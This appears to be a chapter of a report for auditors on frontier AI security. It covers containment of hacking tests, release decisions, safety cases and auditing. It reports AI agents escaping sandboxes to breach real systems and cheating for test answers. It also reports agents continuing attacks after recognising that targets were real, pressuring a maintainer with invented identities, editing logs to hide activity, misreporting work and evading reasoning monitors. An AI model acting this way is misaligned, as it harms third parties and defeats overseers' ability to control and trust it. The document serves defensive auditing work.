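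## Keeping tests of dangerous models contained

The most informative tests use a capable model with its safeguards off, and an outside firm often runs them. A test can therefore cause the harm it is meant to measure. The model may attack real computers, or someone may use the tester's access to misuse or steal the model. Testers run the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep it away from real targets. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that models under test had attacked real targets anyway. None reported the theft of a developer's weights.

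### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had told the police but did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its agents had been working on ExploitGym, a difficult hacking test, in a sandbox that should have kept them off the internet. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

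The agents were looking for the answers to their test. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, copied four private code repositories and collected working credentials, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

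Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed or failed to act on several chances to stop this earlier. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced it to ExploitGym but advised that nobody needed to stop the run. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over an internal service. It made repairs and restarted its hacking tests two days later, and by 8 July the agents were back online. OpenAI stopped ExploitGym only after another alarm on 19 July, 54 days after agents had first reached the internet.

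OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the monitors the company uses to read models' reasoning weren't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident.

The test also contributed. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but carried on because they wrongly believed the scoring system would require more.

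OpenAI now requires two independent layers of network isolation for risky model code. It monitors the reasoning in all tests and reinforcement learning runs that give tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also locked down the research model's weights. Agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters on 19 July, so an auditor of weight security should ask what a thief with that control could have reached.

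### The open connection at Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own hacking test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Irregular ran the test environments for all six. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left it on.

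| Model | Runs | Consequences | Did the model stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took a company's credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | No, although it recognised in every run that the target was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and used credentials it stole from a security company | No, it persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation |
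| An internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Yes, after concluding that the target was real |

The earliest incident dates from April, but Anthropic did not find the first signs until 23 July. It notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed anything, and it was still trying to contact the third when it published its account on 30 July.

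Anthropic first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to both. The later view fits the evidence better, because a wrong setting doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real.

Other developers had the same problem. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. Irregular told the online publication ComplexDiscovery that Meta's case arose from the issue Anthropic had disclosed. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that one scenario affected "a few" of the firm's customers, without naming them. Irregular had invented a company name that turned out to match a real domain.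 Several developers rely on the same testing firm, so one mistake there can affect them all.

Irregular says that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Spot checks are unlikely to find anything so rare. If Anthropic had read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts out of its 141,006, it would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing any of the six.

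### AISI's 19 unsanctioned actions

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on simulated networks. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

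The actions began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran.

Mythos 5 broke the rules in 9 of its 43 runs, compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates aren't good estimates of how often the models misbehave. The runs weren't independent, because later agents reused accounts left by earlier ones. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules, though agents broke the rules in correctly configured runs too. AISI now requires a reason for granting internet access and is adding live monitoring and checks that each task has a legitimate solution.

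The victim in the OpenAI case had gone to the police before it knew who was responsible, which makes it hard to believe that OpenAI's disclosure was a stunt. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators suspected that the summer's disclosures were meant to show off powerful models.

### Ways to give outsiders access

In all these tests the model itself caused the trouble, but a developer also has to consider what people could do with a tester's access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, divides access into three levels. At the first, testers send requests and see answers. At the second, they get partial access to the model's internals, such as token probabilities, and may be able to train it further. At the third, they can examine everything, including the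 weights and training data.

These levels mainly describe how much of a model a tester can see. An auditor also needs to know whether the filters are on and where the model runs, which gives four common arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the tester can learn | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | What a customer could get, and how well the safeguards hold | Answers useful for distillation, and any jailbreak the tester finds |
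| Interface without filters | What the model can do when nothing blocks it | A dangerous model, to anyone who steals the tester's key |
| Secure room on the developer's premises | With access to the weights, how the model works inside and what further training adds | The weights, to the people in the room, and the tester's methods, to the developer |
| Copy at a government institute | The same, without the developer watching | Another copy of the weights, on a site the developer doesn't control |

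The first two arrangements don't give the tester the weights, and they are enough for most hacking tests. Testing whether a model is hiding its abilities may require retraining it, but the developer can often do that for the tester. Only research on the model's internals clearly needs the third or fourth arrangement. A copy at an institute belongs on the auditor's list of copies, and the institute has to meet the same security level as the developer.

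Hurel and colleagues also rate how much each type of access adds to each risk. They consider permission to change a model's internals the most dangerous overall, because an attacker could remove safeguards or add a back door. For theft, however, they rate reading the internals as high risk and changing them as medium. They also rate ordinary queries as medium, because they allow distillation. They based the ratings, which they call indicative, on published research and workshops with experts. Google supported the project, and some of the experts worked for AI companies, which have an interest in how much access outsiders get.

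The report recommends sensible controls, such as tester accounts that expire automatically, a security assessment of the testing firm before it gets access, and environments from which nobody can export data. It assigns every control to the developer or to both parties, never to the tester alone. Shared responsibility can fail, as it did when Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about the internet connection. For each control, an auditor should ask for the name of one person who checks it.

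Hurel and colleagues focus on people who abuse or mishandle access, and largely set aside models that misbehave on their own. Such models caused all the incidents above, which became public in the months after their report came out in May 2026. A developer could therefore follow the report's advice on access and still run an unsafe test.

### Checking the test environment

An auditor should make six checks before a test with reduced safeguards begins:

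- The network is closed when tested from inside. The auditor works from the machine that the model will use and tries to contact an outside computer, both directly and through every service the machine can reach. Anthropic also wants testers to have the model itself try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
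- The environment contains no live credentials. The auditor searches files, settings and shared services for passwords and keys, and tries any that turn up. Even the key that connects the test to the model should stay outside.
- A named person can stop the run at any hour. The auditor triggers an alarm at night, without warning the staff on duty, and times how long the run continues.
- The logs are outside the environment, where the model can't change them. During AISI's test, one agent edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless.
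- Every target is simulated. The auditor looks up each company name, domain and software package again before each run, because someone may have registered a name since the last one.
- The tester has a plan for notifying anyone the model harms. It should say who makes contact, how quickly, and what evidence the victim will receive.

The person who can stop the run also needs clear instructions to do so. OpenAI's staff could have stopped ExploitGym on 27 June and decided not to. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting the problem, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An attack could therefore continue for an hour after it is detected. If the 17,000 events at Hugging Face were spread evenly over 60 hours, about 280 would happen in that hour. An automatic stop is much safer.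 Anthropic has built one for its internal tests that blocks a suspicious action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person.

The auditor should also read the model's instructions. Anthropic now asks testers to state limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. If such a claim is false, the model may conclude that real systems are part of the exercise. An order still applies when the network settings are wrong, though a model can disobey it.

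### What tighter containment costs

Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. This is a fair point, but it doesn't excuse most of the incidents. Only AISI had chosen realism over isolation. OpenAI and Anthropic both intended their models to be offline, so working containment would have given them the test they had planned.

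Open network access can also make a result less accurate. OpenAI wanted to know whether its agents could find and exploit flaws, but many of them looked for the answers instead. A closed network with copies of the websites and tools that the task requires prevents much of this. Although such a network takes work to build and a model may notice that the network is artificial, testers should start with one and open specific connections only if they can explain what they would otherwise fail to measure.

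Automatic stops also affect the score. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and has 10 runs stopped for leaving the permitted area. Its score is 60 per cent if the stopped runs count as failures, but it might have solved up to 70 tasks if those runs had continued. The tester should report the stopped runs separately, since they are also evidence of how the model behaves.

Tighter rules can make outside testers less independent, because the developer usually writes the rules. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, and resumed them after asking testers to commit to its new practices. That was a reasonable response to three break-ins, but a developer could use the same power to delay a test whose result it feared. Working inside the company would make a tester depend on it even more. It helps if the developer applies the same rules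 to its own tests, as Anthropic says it does, and if the tester keeps its own logs and is allowed to publish the reason for any delay.

The schedule may be the hardest problem. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations on a new model, so a full day spent checking the sandbox would take a third to a half of that time. The developer and tester can do most of the checks in advance with an older model, but they still have to run the escape test with the new one, because it may find a way out that the older model missed. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and its agents still got out through flaws that nobody had known about. For the test to be both safe and useful, the developer has to give the tester more than three days.

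## Turning findings into a release decision

When the tests are over, the developer has a list of findings that might include a jailbreak that took a specialist 26 hours, a contractor's login that gave access to the weights, and a model that sometimes attacked systems outside its assignment. Someone then has to judge how serious each one is, compare the model with a standard the developer set beforehand, and take responsibility for releasing it or not.

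### From a finding to a decision

A finding is more severe if it could cause more harm, if more people could exploit it, and if the harm is harder to undo. A security gap that exposes the weights is therefore worse than a jailbreak that would do similar damage, because a developer can block a jailbreak but can't recall stolen weights.

The developer then compares the capability test results with its capability thresholds to see how much protection the model needs. The safeguard and security tests show whether the model has that protection.

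Next, the company makes repairs and retests the version it will sell. It is better to choose the launch date after the retest, because if customers already expect the model in two days, managers will be tempted to accept a repair that only partly works.

Finally, someone has to write the argument down. Engineers in safety-critical industries call this document a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters because an argument for letting a dozen chosen companies use a model doesn't justify selling it to everyone.

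A safety case about theft might start from the claim that a criminal gang couldn't steal the weights. This has to be true of every copy, so the argument has a branch for each one, and each branch has to end in evidence, such as a log review or a serious break-in attempt that failed. In the invented audit where a cloud partner had not supplied its logs, the partner's branch would have no evidence, so the main claim would be unproven even if the evidence for every other copy was strong. A manager could easily miss this in a summary that listed three passes and one open question.

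### Who decides and who can object

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires sufficient safeguards before the release of a model with High capability, and both before release and during development for a model with Critical capability. High means the model could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical means it could introduce unprecedented ones. According to OpenAI's announcement of the framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own safety leaders, can recommend approval, further tests or stronger protection. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees the process.

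OpenAI has added checks earlier in the release process since its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research in sandboxes, use by employees, and release to customers, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. The advisory group "may" review the resulting decisions, so an auditor should ask which ones it has to review. In August the company said it would revise the framework, but it was still applying the April 2025 version in late October, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026).

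The framework also has an exception for competition. Fortune (2025) reported that the new framework divided safety experts, and that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective. The exception makes some sense, because a second dangerous model adds less risk than the first. But if several companies have such a clause, one careless release could lead all of them to loosen their rules.

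Anthropic's procedure centres on its risk reports, which assess the dangers of its models and the protections against them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets rules for choosing outside reviewers of these reports and for what the reviewers may see. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic's list of changes, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board and has no financial stake in the company, has been able to request such a review and has had to approve the reviewers. This gives the Trust a way to support an objection with evidence, but requesting a review does not itself stop a release.

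Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds, which a model reaches before it becomes dangerous. When a model reaches one, internal councils such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan. Under the 2025 version of its framework, the company also reviews a safety case before it launches a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels.

None of these procedures gives an outsider a veto. But an auditor can check whether internal objections have any effect by asking for records of every recommendation leadership overruled and every launch a reviewer delayed. If a company has released models for two years without any internal objections, its reviewers are probably not doing much.

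### The possible decisions

A developer can do more than release a model or keep it.

| Decision | Findings that favour it | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | The model is below the threshold, or its safeguards held in a retest | Attacks that nobody tried |
| Release with some functions blocked | The danger is confined to one field, and filters can recognise requests in it | Jailbreaks, and honest specialists who lose the functions |
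| Release to chosen customers | The safeguards fail against skilled attackers, but the model is valuable to defenders | Misuse by a customer's staff, or by someone with their login |
| Delay | A repair is ready but nobody has retested it, or a result is unclear | Theft, and accidents in internal use |
| No release | The model misbehaves without any attacker, and retraining hasn't fixed it | The same, for as long as the company keeps the model |

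Limiting access is a good response to a safeguard failure. A million anonymous users will find even a rarely successful jailbreak, but 30 vetted companies might not, and the developer can monitor each company closely.

Cancelling a model's launch does little to reduce the risk of weight theft, because the company still has the original copies of the weights. It does avoid the somewhat higher risk that comes with a public launch, when the company has to copy the weights to more servers and sites. Only deleting the weights would end the risk, and a company that has spent heavily on training a model will usually want to keep it for research or build the next version from it.

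### Three releases with limits

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and use a computer for a customer. OpenAI had no definite evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the agent as having High capability in biology as a precaution. According to the agent's system card, AISI found seven universal jailbreaks before the launch. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and released the agent without ChatGPT's memory feature, so that a hostile website couldn't get it to reveal stored information about a customer.

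The US government's testing centre, CAISI, then examined the released agent and found two security flaws. An attacker who combined them with a trick that took over the agent could control the computer it was using and impersonate the customer on websites where the customer had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. Thorough tests of the biology safeguards had justified one part of the release decision, but they did not address this danger.

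In April 2026, Anthropic set stricter limits on Claude Mythos Preview, offering it only to selected companies. The model was exceptionally good at hacking, and Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start. Unauthorised use by a vendor's contractors soon showed that this restriction depended on the security of companies Anthropic didn't control.

Even a perfectly enforced restriction would have given defenders only a temporary advantage. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did as well as the first version of Mythos Preview on one of AISI's simulated networks. How long an advantage lasts depends on how quickly rivals catch up, so a company that limits access should say what it expects the selected customers to repair in that time and check whether they do.

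With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI blocked functions instead. On 7 August 2026 it determined that the model might have Critical cyber capability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by monitoring every use of the model that involved tools and keeping many research tasks paused until they met stricter security requirements. The monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. On 1 September OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical, and two days later it released the model, reserving the strongest cyber functions for a small group of testers.

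The company went from suspicion to release in 27 days. Its own rules require it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. An auditor should therefore ask for that specification and compare its date with the dates when training and testing resumed.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate work by people defending their systems. OpenAI also said later tests indicated that the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. This is encouraging, but a result for one known attack provides little evidence about whether the safeguards would stop future ones.

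Less than eight weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, which it also rates as Critical. Help Net Security reports that Terra costs $1 per million input tokens and keeps the protections built for Astra. Those protections therefore have to keep the same functions blocked on a cheap model that OpenAI recommends for jobs such as reading invoices, and a single flaw in them could affect both models.

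### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, the model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and could handle complex jobs with less help, but it sometimes continued with a task without checking with the user and used outside services when this could be risky. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model did not accurately disclose what it had done in some tests.

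On 28 September OpenAI called off the release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). OpenAI wanted a model that keeps working when a task gets hard but stays within its permissions. Training had made this model somewhat more persistent at the expense of staying within its permissions.

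GPT-6.1 Astra could cause trouble for a customer who had done nothing wrong, so limiting access with filters and customer checks, which keep dangerous people away from a model, would not have solved the problem. Honest reporting also matters because a supervisor who gets a false account of an agent's actions won't know when to step in.

OpenAI dropped the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra but hoped to reuse its underlying model, and released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, on 17 November. According to the system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

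OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1 Astra for two faults, one of which was poor reporting. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was worse at reporting than the model already on sale. GPT-6.2 Astra's fault may well have been much smaller than GPT-6.1 Astra's, but an outsider would need the pass mark and both models' scores to know whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard or OpenAI lowered it.

The new model was also easier to jailbreak in early tests, so OpenAI made it refuse more. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that this made it less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work, even though, in OpenAI's own tests, it is better at exploiting flaws.

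### One set of findings, two answers

Two careful people can agree on every finding and still disagree about whether to release the model. The hypothetical virology model, after its broad repair, is an example. The red team had reached its weights through a contractor's laptop. The developer believes it has closed that route, but a proper retest will take six weeks.

One manager follows a strict rule that allows the company to release a model only if it meets every requirement for its threshold. Another follows an added-risk rule, which allows release if it makes the world only slightly more dangerous than keeping the model in-house.

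| Finding | Strict rule | Added-risk rule |
|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards, the model gives useful help on 310 of 400 dangerous requests | It is over the threshold, so it needs strong safeguards and SL3 | Customers can't use the model in this state |
| With safeguards, 3 of 400 get through, and 200 hours of work produced no universal jailbreak | Requirement met | A small added risk |
| A contractor's laptop led to the weights in nine days, and nobody has retested the repair | Requirement not met | Almost the same risk with or without a release |
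| Decision | Delay for at least six weeks | Release now and retest at the same time |

Suppose the company estimates a 4 per cent chance that someone steals the weights during those six weeks if it waits, and a 5 per cent chance if it releases the model, because more servers will hold a copy. The strict rule allows at most 2 per cent, so the model fails. The added-risk rule counts only the extra one percentage point, and the second manager thinks the model's benefits to medicine justify that extra risk.

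The second manager has a point, since waiting removes only a fifth of the danger. But the same argument would excuse almost any security gap, because the weights always exist by the time a company considers a release. A company that always accepted this argument could train ever more dangerous models and never have to delay one because of poor security. The strict rule gives managers a reason to finish the repair, because they can't sell the model until they do.

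For this reason, the strict rule is better for security gaps, although it still applies too late, because the question of whether a company can protect a model's weights should come before it trains the model. The added-risk rule is more useful for safeguards, where a release creates most of the danger.

### Deciding before training

On 28 September 2026, the day it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed making part of the decision earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants and new abilities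 keep emerging.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review the document, and each could veto the run. The managers responsible for the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alarm in time, the run would pause automatically. Individual vetoes are better than a group that only makes recommendations, though everyone holding one would work for the same chief executive.

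The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the proposal covers this stage of training but not internal use or public release. The proposal is also mostly about models that misbehave, so a company could follow it and still train a model whose weights a criminal gang could steal. An auditor would want a section on theft that names the required security level and shows that every place where the weights will be stored already meets it.

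At the time of the proposal, OpenAI had paused training after a research model got limited internet access during training. It resumed on 1 October, three days after the proposal, once it had tightened its defences and cut the training systems off from the internet. By November it said it had introduced safety cases. It would be useful to know whether there was one for the October restart, and whether anyone with a veto considered using it.

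Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. If the measures weren't ready, Anthropic would pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, replaced that promise with published safety goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update so far.

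Anthropic's main reason was that if one careful company paused, the world could become less safe, because the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also said that tests often can't establish whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that one company can't reach the highest security levels without government help. RAND had reached a similar conclusion about SL5.

Critics replied that Anthropic's employees had told them in conversation that the policy was a firm commitment, and that outsiders should hold the company to it. Defenders pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The defenders are right about the text, but a promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing would hurt the company, and people who relied on this one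 learned that Anthropic would reconsider it in that situation.

Competition from less careful rivals is also a weaker reason to relax weight security than to relax other precautions, because a lead is worth little if a rival can steal the model. A company that relaxes its other rules because of such rivals still has a good reason to keep its rule on theft strict.

After dropping the promise, Anthropic still delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident, according to the Greek news site InfoCom, which cited TechCrunch. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, so the delay came before the new weights existed.

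### Whether developers mark their own work

The Michael Dukakis Institute, a US think tank, objects that OpenAI set the scale and the "Critical" threshold and also does the assessment. Nobody outside the company can say whether "Critical" has an equivalent at another developer. The institute also grants that OpenAI disclosed an unusual amount about Astra, including facts against its own interest.

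The objection applies to almost every step of the procedure. A developer writes the threshold, runs most of the tests, grades the findings and decides whether to release the model, while losing money for every week of delay. It can also reorganise the people who advise it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

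Outside testers provide some independent evidence, which doesn't always match the company's. OpenAI's own biology tests showed little change between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but the testing firm Sequitur Research found large improvements, according to thezvi. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both results, but it still decided for itself which to believe.

Outsiders also rarely get to check whether flaws have been fixed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

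Still, developers have repeatedly made decisions that hurt their own business, which suggests that their procedures are not just for show. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest deployment models for two weeks in August, held back its largest planned run for longer, and dropped GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks before launch. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from most potential customers.

These cases are good evidence that the companies can decide against a release, but weaker evidence that they do so often enough. OpenAI had a commercial reason to reject GPT-6.1 Astra, because few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. It had a replacement on sale seven weeks after cancelling the launch. It would be more convincing if a company held back a model that behaved perfectly and that customers would love, because it couldn't yet protect the weights.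 None of the four decisions was like that, although Anthropic says its protections aren't designed to stop the most capable states.

In late November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies should have to prove their safeguards are sufficient each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. They want to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist admits that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity figures, and that outsiders can't verify the ones OpenAI has published. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

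A developer could answer much of the objection without waiting for common standards by fixing its pass marks before testing and giving a dated copy to someone outside the company. OpenAI could then show whether GPT-6.2 Astra passed the test that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

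## Who may audit, and what the law requires

It takes an auditor to check whether a company met its pass marks, although anyone can keep a dated copy of them. The auditor might be a company employee, a hired firm, an outside evaluator working inside the company, or a government institute. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Most other rules leave the choice to the company, so it matters what each kind of auditor can see and who pays for the work.

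### Four kinds of auditor

| Auditor | Access | Expertise | Independence | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit department | Potentially everything | Knows the company's systems, but may be new to auditing | Reports to the board, but works for the company | The company |
| Hired firm | Whatever the contract allows | Knows auditing and has seen other companies' mistakes | Has no part in the company's decisions, but wants the next contract | Usually the company |
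| Embedded evaluator | About as much as an employee has, for months or years | Learns the systems on the job | Depends on who employs the evaluator | The company, a donor or a regulator |
| Government institute | Whatever the law or an agreement allows | Knows about hostile states, but can't match the industry's pay | Has no client to lose, but may face political pressure | Taxpayers |

An internal audit department checks the rest of the company and reports to the board, not to the managers it checks. Banks and listed companies routinely have one. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) discusses how an AI developer could set one up. Internal auditors already work inside the company's defences, so the company can show them its most sensitive systems without sending data to anyone else. However, outsiders may not believe their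 findings. An engineer who moves from the security team to the audit department may also end up checking controls they helped to build, unless the company requires a waiting period between the two jobs.

How much an auditor can conclude depends on the evidence. Policies and organisation charts show what a company intends, and written procedures show whether it has designed its controls well. An auditor needs interviews, incident records, logs and system settings to find out whether the controls work. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident procedures before its 2017 data breach, but it had not patched known flaws that attackers then used. An auditor who read only the documents would have missed this. Gomez and colleagues therefore think an auditor without technical evidence should give only limited assurance.

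A hired firm looks more independent than an in-house auditor, but the developer has to show outsiders its secrets or accept a shallower audit. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to a detailed list of assumptions, not on the sensitive evidence behind them. Gomez and colleagues favour combining the two, with an in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists where needed. Secrecy is a smaller obstacle to auditing weight security than to researching the model itself, because the auditor needs logs, permissions and a dummy file but can do nearly all the work without opening the real weights.

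Embedded evaluators can watch managers make a decision, whereas other auditors have to reconstruct it from meeting minutes months later. Brundage and colleagues point out that US regulators use this approach at nuclear power plants and the largest financial institutions. An evaluator who spends years among the same colleagues may become reluctant to embarrass them, so it would be sensible to rotate evaluators. If the developer can dismiss them, they are little more independent than internal auditors.

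A government institute can compare a company's defences with classified intelligence about the states that might attack it. Brundage and colleagues expect governments to be necessary for the most demanding audits, but don't want to rely on them entirely, because governments may lack the staff and speed. They suggest that a non-profit body with legal powers could pay more than a government can.

An evaluator can depend financially on a company even if the company pays it no fee. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI for running its models. METR also had to use a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. The findings may well be right, but an evaluator that needs free credits from a company can't easily start an investigation the company doesn't want.

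### How sure the auditor is

RAND's security levels (SLs) describe how strong a defence is. An auditor also has to say how strong the evidence is, and Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this. The two scales are independent, so an auditor can be highly confident that a company falls short of SL3.

| Level | Time and cost | Evidence | What the auditor could still miss |
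|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or more; $300,000 to $600,000 | Tests of one system with its filters on and off, a few internal documents, and the company's own statements | Differences between documents and practice, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Samples of logs and computing records, interviews in several departments, and repeats of some of the company's tests | Problems in anything the auditor didn't sample, long-running concealment |
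| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to every model, system and decision, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several independent teams, surprise inspections, tamper-evident logs, and physical tests of the hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion, chips that someone altered before delivery |

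The costs are rough estimates, which Brundage and colleagues call highly uncertain. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was already possible and AAL-2 could become possible by the middle of the year. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become possible in 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

AAL-1 is nearly useless for weight security, because the auditor largely accepts what the company says and can't locate copies of a model by sending it requests. In the hypothetical audit that found a forgotten backup through an invoice, the company's statement would have been honest but wrong. That auditor checked logs and storage directly, which is closer to AAL-2.

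Even AAL-2 assumes that the company isn't trying to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues give the example of someone carrying weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, which takes moments and is very hard to rule out afterwards. They also warn against generalising from an audit of the most visible part of a company. A developer may secure its public interface without properly protecting its stored weights, or guard its best-known model while nobody checks a special version held in a customer's data centre.

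### What each rule says

Most of the rules require developers to protect weights or to describe how they do so, but set no particular level of security.

| Rule | From when | Weight security | Testing and audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | August 2025 | Adequate protection for the model and its physical infrastructure | The developer must carry out and document adversarial tests of the model |
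| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Large developers must publish how they secure "unreleased model weights" | No annual outside audit |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Cybersecurity safeguards | No annual outside audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; published framework and audits from January 2028 | The same duty as in California | An outside audit every year |
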